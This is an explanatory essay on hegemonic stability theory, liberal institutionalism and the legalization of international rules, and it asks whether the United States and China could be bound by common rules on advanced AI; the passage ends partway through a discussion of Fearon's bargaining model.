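# Hegemony, the Liberal International Order and Binding Rules for Advanced AI

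## What are a hegemon, an international order and a binding rule?

International relations is the study of how states deal with one another when no government stands above them. Scholars have long disagreed about which states make the rules that others follow, and whether those rules outlast the power of the states that made them. The dispute bears on who could make the United States, China and their companies obey a common rule on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors.

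*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons to want a common rule. First, the effects of AI cross borders, and a state that regulates lightly may gain an advantage over its neighbours, who then loosen their own rules to keep up. Second, the developers are multinational firms that work under several legal systems, so no single government can regulate everything they do. In 2023 the world had no central regulator of AI.

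It can be hard to tell whether a rule exists. The day after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed on the military use of AI, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a looser account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". No written statement after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,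 and Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Whether the two presidents made a rule, and whether it binds anyone, depends on how one defines "rule" and "binding".

### Great powers, polarity and hegemons

A great power is a state strong enough, especially militarily, that other states cannot dictate to it. Polarity is the number of great powers in the world. A world with one is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. By the usual count, the Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the great powers, and the years after the Soviet collapse were unipolar. Scholars dispute the present count. Ikenberry (2018), in *The end of liberal international order?*, thought that the unipolar period was ending but preferred to describe the change as power slowly spreading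 away from the West. John Mearsheimer (2019), in *Bound to Fail*, called the emerging world multipolar.

A hegemon is a state with a large enough lead in economic and military power to set and uphold rules for others. Hegemony is easily confused with polarity, which is the number of great powers in the whole world. A state can be a hegemon over only part of the world. Ikenberry credits the United States with hegemonic leadership from 1945 onwards, although for more than four decades it faced a rival great power outside its control. Within its own bloc, the United States ran the alliances, led the management of the economy and upheld the common rules.

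Ikenberry describes what the United States supplied in those years as public goods, "or at least 'club goods'". A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The members of a club can keep outsiders from using a club good. NATO's guarantee of defence, for example, covers only its members. The distinction is relevant to AI because a hegemon might supply safety rules that protect everyone, including its rival, or it might supply them only to its friends.

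### Institutions, orders and what makes an order liberal

An international institution is a set of rules that states agree on. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an institution with a staff and a procedure for settling disputes, but a treaty that no organisation administers is also an institution.

An international order is a set of institutions that together govern how member states deal with one another. Its membership may be narrow, though Mearsheimer calls an order "international" only if it includes all the great powers, and "bounded" if it leaves out at least one. A thick order strongly affects what its members do in both economic and military matters, while a thin one is narrow in scope or weak.

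Ikenberry traces liberal internationalism to five convictions. Its adherents want open trade and exchange, and they want states to deal with one another under rules, if only loosely. They expect some cooperation on security. They believe reform can tame power politics, at least to a degree, and that membership in the order should help states move towards liberal democracy. A common rule on AI needs the conviction about rules and perhaps the one about security. China's one-party government has an obvious reason to reject the conviction about democracy, so the prospects for a common rule depend heavily on whether a state can accept some of the five without the rest.

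### Did the liberal order begin in 1945 or in 1990?

The liberal international order is the set of US-led institutions that promote open trade, multilateral rules and liberal democracy. Ikenberry dates it from 1945, when the United States and its partners began to build the postwar institutions for trade, finance and defence, while Mearsheimer dates it from the end of the Cold War, around 1990.

The German Marshall Fund's *What is the Liberal International Order?* points out that the world's powers never agreed on a text founding a specifically liberal order. They did share the United Nations Charter, which 50 of the 51 original members signed in June 1945, but it rests largely on Westphalian principles, meaning the sovereignty of each state within its borders. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were meant to be global, but Western powers dominated them.

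Ikenberry concedes most of this. He says the postwar liberal order grew up "inside" one half of a bipolar world and spread outwards only when the Soviet Union fell. He and Mearsheimer therefore largely agree about what happened, but they disagree about whether the Western order of the Cold War and the near-global order that followed were one order or two.

The order's start date affects what its history can prove. If it began in 1945, it has lasted some eighty years and spent more than half of them facing a rival of comparable strength, which suggests that a liberal order can survive without unipolarity. Ikenberry can then explain its present troubles as a "crisis of success", in which the order took in many more states with more varied aims after 1990 and outgrew the bargains that had held it together. If the order began in 1990, its whole record comes from a period in which the United States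 had no equal, so the record gives no grounds for expecting the order to survive once that period ends. Mearsheimer holds that it was destined to collapse.

The early date is of limited help for rules on AI, though, because a common rule has to include China. By Ikenberry's account, the liberal order's chief rival was outside it before 1990, so those extra decades are evidence about rules among allies and show little about whether a liberal order can hold adversaries to a common rule.

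In 2018, Ikenberry saw two ways forward for liberal states. They could retreat to a "small and thick" order centred on the Western democracies, or settle for a "large and thin" one, with global principles and institutions for shared dangers such as pandemics and weapons of mass destruction. He does not list AI among these dangers. If we infer that AI belongs with them, the large and thin order is the one with room for China.

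### What makes a rule binding?

A binding rule is one that states have a legal duty to follow. Lawyers and political scientists used to argue over whether international law can bind at all, since no world government enforces it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets aside the test of central enforcement, because virtually no international institution would pass it, and replaces it with three dimensions of legalization.

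- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state, so that others may judge its conduct by international law. If a state breaks such a rule, it owes reparation to those it injured, and they may answer with proportionate measures of their own, such as withdrawing trade concessions. Against a state that ignores a mere declaration they can bring only moral and political complaints.
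- **Precision** is how clearly a rule tells a state what to do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, and "do not drive recklessly" is not.
- **Delegation** is how far states have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it or to make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary without the others. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out two things that people often confuse with legal force: how much a rule demands and whether states comply. A treaty can bind its parties to very little, and a declaration with no legal force can contain the same commitments as a treaty, word for word.

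The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water shows how the grading works. Abbott and colleagues rate it as legally binding and quite precise, with almost no delegation. But a party may withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Most later arms control agreements repeat this clause.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration by Eastern and Western states on security and cooperation in Europe, gets a different grade. Its signatories deliberately avoided any legal obligation by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. It was moderately precise and delegated little.

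The Shenzhen understanding scores low on all of the same scales, at least judging by the public accounts. Neither government has published a text that could create an obligation. Even Bessent's version is imprecise, since he referred in the same remarks to "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different things to an army. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

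Precision and delegation can substitute for each other. When drafters cannot foresee all the conduct they want to forbid, they often write a vague rule and let a court or agency fill it in over time. American antitrust law works this way, as did the competition rules of the early European Economic Community. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such body exists, the states a vague norm is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. A government that dislikes delegation may therefore push for precision, as the United States did in the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court, when it asked for an exact definition of every offence. Both approaches look difficult for AI. A precise limit based on this year's systems may not cover next year's, and a vague one would need an interpreter that both Washington and Beijing accept.

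A rule that starts out weak can become stronger. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were general exhortations. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed rules, and the parties afterwards developed a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. By contrast, the legal force of the whaling rules stayed roughly level for decades, and that of the rules on exchange rates declined.

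### The four jobs of a host, and the kinds of AI rule

For an order or an organisation, "hosting" a rule on AI involves four separate tasks. The first is to negotiate the rule, which takes a forum and an agenda. The second is to get states to adopt it, and because treaties mostly bind states rather than firms, each government must then pass or apply domestic law that binds its companies. The third is to monitor compliance, and the fourth is to punish breaches.

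One body seldom does all four. Some international organisations offer little more than a place to negotiate. Others gather and publish information on what states do, which puts pressure on any state that wants others to trust it. The WTO can authorise trade sanctions, but its member states impose them. International lenders can withhold money. The strongest case that Abbott and colleagues cite is the UN Security Council, which imposed inspections, the destruction of weapons and the payment of compensation on Iraq. The Council could not impose such measures on the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, without their consent, because each holds a veto.

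When states delegate nothing, as with the 1963 test ban, they must monitor one another and decide for themselves how to respond to a violation. Such a rule is still binding. Governments also keep rules for reasons that have little to do with punishment, such as concern for their reputation and the expectation that the other side will reciprocate.

The jobs are harder for some kinds of AI rule than for others. The most demanding kind is a limit on training or deployment, such as a cap on the compute (the chips and data centres) a developer may use for one system. To check such a limit, a monitor would need to know what is happening inside data centres. Some politicians want to go further than a cap. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

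Mandatory testing would require developers to check a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and a duty to report incidents would require them or their governments to disclose serious failures. The aims of the US–China talks on AI include milder versions of both. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists sharing good testing practices and setting up a direct channel for alerting the other side to serious incidents. A reporting duty is easy to agree on, but it depends heavily on the honesty of the party responsible for the incident.

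The remaining kind of rule bans certain uses of AI, such as launching a military operation without a human decision. States can write such a ban in one sentence, but verifying it would mean inspecting command systems that armies hide from their rivals.

Theorists of international order fall into four families that disagree about who can do these jobs. Hegemonic stability theorists claim that an open, rule-governed system needs one dominant state to supply and enforce its rules. Liberal institutionalists argue that states can create and maintain rules for their mutual benefit even without such a state. Robert Cox and Giovanni Arrighi, the theorists of world hegemony, describe leadership of a world order as a mixture of force and consent that works partly through international institutions. Mearsheimer, a realist, maintains that great powers shape institutions to suit their interests and that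 security competition between them limits what any institution can do.

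## Why might one dominant state supply rules that all others use?

Robert Keohane coined "hegemonic stability" in 1980 for a theory he did not accept. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a chapter in Cohen's history of international political economy, credits the theory to the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. All three set it out in the 1970s, within a few years of the collapse of the Bretton Woods system, the largely American monetary arrangement of the postwar decades. Many people saw the collapse as the start of American decline, and all three warned that the open world economy might not survive that decline.

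### Kindleberger's stabiliser

Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* (1973) is a history of the slump that began in 1929, and he wanted to explain why it spread so far and lasted so long. In a slump every government has reasons to raise tariffs and keep capital at home. These measures hurt its trading partners, who then do the same. Kindleberger argued that some country has to do the opposite, partly at its own expense. Cohen lists the three functions he gave to this stabiliser:

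- It keeps its market relatively open, so that countries with goods they cannot sell elsewhere still have a buyer.
- It makes long-term loans abroad, and lends more when business is bad.
- It supplies short-term funds in a financial crisis, as a central bank does for the banks in its own country.

In *The Political Economy of International Relations*, Gilpin (1987) reports that Kindleberger later added some management of exchange rates and some coordination of monetary policies to the dominant state's tasks.

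Britain largely filled this role before 1914. Gilpin, following Kindleberger, credits British emergency lending with moderating the financial crises of 1825, 1836, 1847, 1866 and 1907. After the First World War, Britain still wanted the role but could no longer afford it. It returned to the gold standard with an overvalued pound and had to leave in September 1931. According to a 1973 Kirkus Reviews summary of Kindleberger's book, British governments then worried about the pound and jobs at home, and turned from world leadership to the Commonwealth.

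The United States had the means to supply such rules. In 1928 its economy was more than three times the size of the next largest, according to figures compiled in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner, 1976). But Congress raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, and the second increase set off a wave of protective laws abroad. Much of the money moving between countries in the 1920s went in a circle. Americans lent to Germany, Germany paid reparations to France and Britain, and France and Britain repaid their war debts to the United States. American governments refused to treat the debts and the reparations as connected, and these payments broke down when American lenders cut back in the late 1920s. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold just before a London conference meant to repair the monetary system.

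Kindleberger concluded that the depression was so severe because of "British inability and United States unwillingness" to stabilise the system. This inference rests on one disaster, which has other explanations. Milton Friedman blamed a mistake in monetary policy. Kindleberger dismissed that account as "national, monetary" and "unicausal" (quoted by the Independent Institute). If Friedman was right, a better central bank might have averted the worst without any country leading the world. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, himself allowed that things may have gone better after 1945 because economists knew more, because the United States led, or both. That is a large concession, because governments can keep what they have learned after a hegemon declines.

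Some economists also doubted that markets need a stabiliser, because efficient markets should correct themselves. In *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, Eichengreen defends Kindleberger against this objection, arguing that more recent financial theory gives rigorous reasons to expect markets to be fragile and prone to crises. His argument supports the need for an emergency lender but leaves open whether that lender has to be a single state.

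### A hegemon that serves itself

Kindleberger's stabiliser is benevolent. It carries more than its share of the burden, and everyone gains. Gilpin and Krasner, who both acknowledged his influence, expected a dominant state to be less generous. In their version, the hegemon opens the world economy because openness adds to its own wealth and power, and it uses that power to get other states to join.

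Krasner works out how open trade affects four things that governments want (national income, economic growth, social stability and political power) in countries of different size and development. A large, advanced economy does well on nearly all of them. Its income rises, and it grows faster for as long as it keeps its technological lead. Trade makes up a small part of its economy, and its workers and capital move fairly easily between industries, so foreign competition causes little unrest. For the same reasons, it would lose less than its partners if trade stopped, so it can threaten to cut trade off.

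Small states go along because the gain in income is large and they would have little political power in any case. Middle-sized states are harder to predict. A hegemon can offer them access to its market and cheap exports, or withhold grants and undercut them in third countries. Krasner considers force an inefficient way to change economic policy, though Britain used it on weaker societies, especially India. Security could matter even without the use of force. Napoleon III, for example, signed the Anglo-French trade treaty of 1860 mainly to improve relations with Britain.

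Gilpin adds the hegemon's financial tools. The hegemon profits when foreigners hold its currency, and it can decide who may borrow in its capital markets. It can also open its market to friends and shut out others. He observes that these tools help a hegemon govern the world economy and also let it exploit its position.

Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, separate a "collective goods" version of the theory, which is Kindleberger's, from a "security" version, which is closer to Gilpin's and Krasner's. Under the first, all states want an open and stable economy, and the only obstacle is that each would like the others to pay for it. Under the second, some states may not want it. A government may reject an agreement that would enrich its country if it would enrich a dangerous rival more. A hegemon suffers less from this problem of relative gains because it can open its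 economy without risking its security.

### When will one state pay for everyone?

Kindleberger's version depends on an argument from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Nobody can be kept from enjoying a public good, so everyone is inclined to wait for someone else to provide it. A small state sees that its contribution would hardly change the result. But a state that receives a large enough share of the benefit will provide the good even if nobody helps.

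Suppose a set of rules would bring the world benefits worth 100 and cost 30 to run. A state will pay the whole cost if its share of the benefits is above 30 per cent. A state with 40 per cent gains 40, pays 30 and comes out 10 ahead, while the rest of the world receives 60 and pays nothing. A state with 25 per cent would lose 5, so it declines, and the world forgoes a net gain of 70.

The condition works as a threshold. If the leading state's share falls from 60 per cent to 35, it still has reason to supply the rules alone, but at 29 per cent it no longer does. A hegemon's slow decline might therefore cause no visible damage for decades and then a great deal at once.

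Coercion lowers the share of the benefits a state needs for supplying the rules to be worthwhile. Suppose the rules cost 30 and produce benefits worth 100, of which the hegemon receives 25. If it can make the others contribute 10, it pays only 20 and gains 5. If it can collect 40 from them, it covers the whole cost and keeps 10 in addition to its benefit. The others then pay 40 for benefits worth 75, so they are better off than they would be without the rules, even though the hegemon is exploiting them. This is one reason it can be hard to tell a benevolent hegemon from a coercive one by looking at who gains.

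Snidal (1985) pointed out in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that both versions assume states cannot act collectively. Without this assumption, the hegemon may be unnecessary. If two states have 25 per cent each, each receives 25 from a good that costs 30, so neither will pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays 15 and gains 10. Neither can quit and enjoy the good for free, because the other would then face the whole cost and stop paying.

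Larger groups have more trouble supplying rules. With three states of 25 per cent, any two could run the rules at a net gain, so each would rather leave it to the other two and gain 25 without contributing. If every state has a share of 5 per cent, seven must join before their combined share exceeds 30 per cent, and each gains less than 1. On this reasoning, a few large states can replace a hegemon, but many small ones probably cannot.

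Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation need not vanish as a hegemon declines, but they thought his argument was unsound and supplied a different model. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, holds that a group of great powers took over the hegemon's role from the United States in the mid-1970s.

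A defender of the theory can reply that sharing the cost is easy only when the partners care only about their own gains. If the two shares were instead 28 and 22 per cent, an even split of the cost would leave one state 13 ahead and the other only 7. If the second state fears the first, it may insist on paying 12 while the first pays 18, so that both gain 10. The two would then have to agree on how large each state's share of the benefit is, and each has an incentive to understate its own. Allies may manage this, but the problem is much worse for rivals, so Snidal's two providers seem a much less plausible replacement for a hegemon.

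### Has trade opened and closed with the power of one state?

Krasner tested the theory against the historical record and found mixed results. He measured the openness of world trade by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and the concentration of trade within regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading states' income per head, the size of their economies, and their shares of world trade and investment.

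| Period | Leading economies | World trade | Does hegemony explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain slipping | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain slipping further | Opening | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States largest and most advanced | Closing | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States dominant | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States slipping | Still opening | Not fully |

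The interwar years are the most awkward case. They inspired Kindleberger's book and are consistent with his account, since he says only that the world needs a leader and that it lacked one then. They are harder for Krasner to explain. If a large, advanced economy gains from open trade, the United States should have wanted it in the 1920s, but it raised its tariffs instead. One possible defence is that the American lead was still too small. In the late 1920s the American share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than its nearest rival's, while Britain's share in the late nineteenth century had been about twice that of any other state. Krasner left open whether the United States could have established an open system, but thought it clear that American policymakers had made little effort to do so.

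His solution was to add a delay. He concluded that states change course only after a shock, and that each choice strengthens the domestic groups that benefit from it. Britain repealed its tariffs on grain after the potato famine of the 1840s. Free trade then enriched the bankers and exporters who would later resist closing the economy, and ruined the farmers who might have demanded protection. In the United States, a century of tariffs had built up industries that depended on them, and committees in Congress gave almost any such group a hearing. Congress handed more of the decision to the president only after the Depression.

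This is persuasive history, but it weakens the theory considerably. If policy can lag behind power by decades, and nobody can predict how long, almost any sequence of events fits the theory. It also means that whether a state does what its lead makes possible depends on its domestic politics.

Papers by Timothy McKeown and Arthur Stein, mentioned in Keohane (1982), *The demand for international regimes*, also question whether Britain belongs in the test as a hegemon. Krasner's own figures show that by 1860 the American economy was larger than the British one, and Britain never persuaded the United States to lower its tariffs. Krasner answers that Britain opened trade only in the area where it had influence, as the theory predicts. That is reasonable, but it means the nineteenth-century order covered only part of the world.

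The clearest evidence against the early theory came from Krasner, one of its founders, who worked with Webb to compare the forecasts of the 1970s with what had happened by the late 1980s. They first checked American power on six measures. The American share of the output of the industrial democracies in the OECD fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, and was still 40 per cent in 1986. The American share of the world's monetary reserves fell from half in 1950 to 15.5 per cent in 1970 and changed little afterwards. Yet trade had continued to grow faster than production, and financial flows between countries had increased dramatically. Oil prices and exchange rates had been unstable and growth had slowed, but the open system had not collapsed.

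Cohen thinks the premise was wrong, because American power had never declined as much as the theorists supposed. The threshold in the calculation above supports him, since a hegemon can lose much of its power and still have reason to supply the rules. But the theory's founders had dated the decline. Kindleberger thought that the United States had ceased to be a hegemon between 1963 and 1971, and Gilpin thought that it had certainly lost much of its ability to act as one by the mid-1970s. They also made a testable forecast, which proved wrong, that joint action by the United States, Western Europe and Japan would not be enough to keep the system open and stable.

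Webb and Krasner defend the theory by turning to its security version. The states that kept trading freely were mostly American allies facing the Soviet Union, which the debate had largely ignored. The United States had tolerated Japanese import restrictions and the European Common Market to keep both within its sphere, and its military protection gave them a strong reason to accept an open system. If these security ties held the system together, its survival shows that allies can keep rules as their leader's economic lead shrinks, but it is little evidence about whether rivals can.

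Six periods and two hegemons are a small sample. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, examined how trade relates to the concentration of capabilities, meaning how unevenly states share power. Concentration comes in degrees, which matters for Krasner's argument. Krasner expected a world with one giant to be the most open, a world of many small advanced states to be fairly open, and a world of a few large states at unequal levels of development to be closed. Spreading power more widely could therefore reduce openness at first and later increase it. A test that only compares years with and without a hegemon would miss this pattern, because it would treat a world of many small states and a world of a few large ones as the same.

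### Are the goods public at all?

The other assumption Snidal attacked is that the hegemon supplies public goods. Open trade under the postwar trade agreements was a club good, because countries could be excluded from it. Gilpin calls open trade a public good, arguing that a tariff cut offered to one country must be extended to all. But the cuts extended only to members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, and some agreements from the trade talks of the 1970s benefited only the countries that signed them. Gilpin's own account of American leverage also depends on exclusion, since it requires that the United States be able to deny its market to unfriendly countries.

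Confusing excludable benefits with public goods undermines Kindleberger's version of the theory. If members can exclude anyone who refuses to contribute, free riding is not a problem, and a group of states can fund the institution through its membership terms without a hegemon. Snidal therefore wanted to limit the theory to the smaller set of problems where exclusion is impossible. Financial stability is a better candidate than trade because banking panics spread between members and non-members.

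If anything, the fact that states can be excluded from open trade supports the coercive version. Exclusion is a punishment, and the state with the largest market or the most sought-after technology can impose it most severely. A defender can drop the claim that open trade is a public good and still argue that a dominant state is best placed to make others obey.

In the 1980s, John Conybeare also questioned whether a hegemon would want free trade at all. A country that buys enough to influence world prices can profit from a tariff, because foreign sellers will lower their prices to keep its business. The largest economy should therefore be the most tempted to exploit the rest. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), Gowa argued that critics had overstated the objections about free trade, public goods and small groups. She replied to Conybeare that a hegemon expects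 to deal with the same countries for a long time and may refrain from exploiting them for the sake of its reputation. This only works if the government looks far enough ahead, and American trade policy in the 1920s suggests that one cannot count on that.

### The Kindleberger trap

Shortly before Donald Trump first took office, the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) applied the lesson of the 1930s to China in *The Kindleberger Trap*. He worried that a growing China might do too little, as the United States did between the wars. It might enjoy the benefits of an international order without contributing to it, leaving nobody to supply global public goods such as financial stability or a stable climate. The better-known "Thucydides trap" is a different danger, that an established power will go to war because it fears a rising one.

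Nye found the evidence on China mixed. China had become the second-largest funder of UN peacekeeping, and its new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank followed international rules and cooperated with the World Bank. But in 2016 it had rejected an international tribunal's judgment against its claims in the South China Sea. Nye thought China wanted more influence within the existing order and did not want to overthrow it, though American pressure might change that.

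In Kindleberger's history of the 1930s, the old leader was willing to lead but unable, and the new one was able but unwilling. Chen (2017) argued in *China's Global Governance Challenge and Domestic Reforms* that the roles had since reversed. The United States was still the stronger power but refused its responsibilities, while China was eager to do more but lacked the capability. Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* similarly describes a United States that refuses to supply global public goods and has no clear successor. The gap in leadership is the same as in the 1930s, but the remedy differs. If Chen is right, a change of policy in Washington would help, and waiting for China to become more public-spirited would not help much.

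Nye's version also doesn't require a single state to provide global public goods, as Kindleberger's does. He writes that coalitions led by the largest powers provide them, which is closer to Snidal's small group than to "one stabilizer". On this view, the trap is a shortage of contributors, and two or three large states could escape it together if they agreed on how much each would contribute.

### What the theory requires of a binding rule

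Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner wrote about trade and money, so applying their theory to rules on other subjects, including AI, is an inference. The first requirement is still that somebody expects to gain more from the rule than it costs to negotiate, monitor and enforce, after counting whatever can be collected from others. In the original theory this is a single state, though under Snidal's amendment it may be a few.

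The dominant state must also want the rule. Gilpin argues that power alone does not produce a liberal economy, which requires a hegemon, a liberal ideology and interests that the major powers share. He says a hegemon without a liberal commitment is more likely to build an empire, and cites the Soviet bloc. A rule on a dangerous technology may not require a liberal ideology, but the leading state surely needs some settled purpose and domestic groups strong enough to support it.

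The third prerequisite limits a hegemon the most. Gilpin writes that a hegemon "can encourage but cannot compel other powerful states" to follow the rules of an open economy. It has leverage over countries that need its markets, credit or technology, but a state of comparable strength must see its own advantage in following the rules. Even weaker states obey more readily if they regard the hegemon's lead as legitimate. Gilpin expects the arrangement to weaken once other states see the rules as self-serving, or once the hegemon's own citizens decide that others are cheating.

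Gilpin expects every hegemon to decline, partly because open markets spread its technology and wealth to competitors. But he agrees with Kindleberger that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, and Keohane built a rival theory on this point. The trading and monetary rules of the nineteenth century outlasted Britain's lead by decades. A hegemon is therefore most needed when a rule is created, and again in a crisis, when someone has to act quickly and make sacrifices.

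Keohane's summary of the theory associates hegemony with rules that are "relatively precise and well obeyed". In Abbott and colleagues' terms, that suggests high precision and probably little delegation, since a state that can interpret and enforce the rules itself has less need for a court. The hegemon's own compliance is the weak point. It may have the same legal obligation as other states, but none of them is strong enough to make it comply.

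## Can rules arise or survive without a dominant state?

Keohane named hegemonic stability theory and then wrote the best-known reply to it. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (1984) accepted that the United States could no longer make and enforce the rules of the world economy and would become less willing to invest in leadership. He still expected states to keep cooperating, and explained why in a book published the same year.

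Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, concedes that American power built the postwar institutions for trade and money, and he assumes, as realists do, that governments are rational and selfish. He distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Governments are in harmony when each one's policy happens to suit the others, so none has to change. They cooperate when they adjust policies that would otherwise clash. Cooperation in this sense can include threats and hard bargaining, and even a hegemon depends on it.

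### What selfish states get from institutions

Keohane starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that two parties can resolve a conflict by bargaining, without an authority stepping in. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The laundry could dry its clothes indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000, for example, to stop, which leaves both $5,000 better off.

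Coase's result requires clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining. States have none of these, so Keohane used the result to explain why governments miss agreements that would benefit them all, and why they set up institutions (he calls them "regimes") to supply part of what is missing.

Most simply, a standing institution makes bargaining easier by giving governments a place to meet, a staff, and principles they need not renegotiate for every new problem. It also groups issues together, so a ministry that handles two issues under the same institution can give way on one to gain on the other. If the issues belong to different ministries, such a trade requires one ministry to lose for the other's benefit, and it will probably resist.

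Keohane thinks information is more important still. Buyers of used cars know that the seller knows more than they do, so they offer less, and owners of good cars decide not to sell. Governments likewise give less weight to a promise when they cannot tell what the partner intends. An institution gives them standards for judging one another's conduct, and its staff can supply the same facts to every member. Keohane adds that open governments find it easier than secretive ones to convince others. American officials complained that Washington leaked "like a sieve", but the leaks let foreigners see how much support an agreement had there.

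Institutions also make a breach on one issue affect a state's dealings on others. A government might gain by granting import quotas to its makers of nuts and bolts if it considers only that industry. But the quotas would violate GATT rules that cover trade in general, and its trading partners might respond by closing their markets to its semiconductors.

When Keohane wrote, GATT members had used the agreement's provisions for formal retaliation only once, and ineffectively. Punishing a violator is a burden, and each victim would prefer that another state took it on. Keohane relies more on reputation to explain why states comply, because a government that breaks its word later gets worse terms or fewer agreements. But reputation deters only the breaches that others can see, and a very powerful state may find partners whatever its record.

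### Keeping old rules and making new ones

Keohane argues that states can keep existing rules after the hegemon declines, and that they can also create new rules without a hegemon. He has better evidence for the first claim.

The argument that rules can outlast a dominant state starts with the effort of building an institution, which nobody can recover. Members might all prefer somewhat different rules but still keep the existing ones, because otherwise they would have to start again. Their officials have also learned a lot about one another's governments. Keohane borrows a model from the economist Oliver Williamson, who studied industries with only a few firms. In this model, a group can settle at a high or a low level of cooperation, and reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there.

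Trade in the 1970s and early 1980s fits this account. Industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. Governments increased protection for steel and textiles, but often by pressing foreign producers to accept "voluntary" export limits, which got around the GATT without openly breaking it.

This evidence has two weaknesses. If Cohen is right that American power had not really declined, the rules had not yet had to survive without a hegemon. And Keohane mainly studied rich market economies, most of which also relied on American military protection.

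Creating rules without a hegemon requires more than maintaining existing ones. Governments must recognise that they have common interests, and there must be few enough of them to watch one another and respond to cheating. Keohane's example is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the price shock of 1973–74 to share supplies in an emergency. This is a weak example because the United States was by far the agency's largest member, and Keohane suggests that the founders also wanted to strengthen American alliances. He also cautions that states may fail to create an institution that would benefit them all.

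### When does a promise pay?

The game theory behind Keohane's argument is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states have agreed to a limit, and in each round each of them can comply or cheat. There are four possible payoffs:

- **T**, the temptation, is what a state gets if it cheats while the other complies.
- **R**, the reward, is what each gets if both comply.
- **P**, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat.
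- **S**, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets if it complies while the other cheats.

T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. R must also be greater than the average of T and S, or the two players could do better by taking turns cheating than by cooperating. If they play only once, each is better off cheating whatever the other does, so both get P although both would prefer R.

Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. It reflects both the government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose also that after a single breach neither state ever complies again, a harsh punishment that game theorists call a "grim trigger". A state that always complies receives

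R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats now receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that weight, complying and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so a selfish state keeps its promise without a hegemon or a court to enforce it. Keohane's illustrative payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 also give 0.5. S does not appear in the formula because a state deciding whether to cheat expects the other to comply, but a very low S will make states wary of signing at all.

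If T rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. A rule is therefore harder to keep when one successful breach could bring a large advantage, as some people expect of advanced AI. Secrecy also makes a rule harder to keep. If a state can cheat for n rounds before anyone notices, δⁿ has to reach the threshold instead of δ. With the original payoffs, the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 if a breach stays hidden for two rounds, and to about 0.84 if it stays hidden for four. An institution that only monitors can therefore make a rule hold by detecting breaches sooner, even though it punishes nobody.

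Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that expect each other to cheat will both keep cheating, however patient they are.

### A long future also makes states stubborn

In the game above, the two states already know what they have agreed to. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that they first have to choose among many possible agreements and will disagree about which is best. So in his model, the states first bargain over the terms and then play the repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce them.

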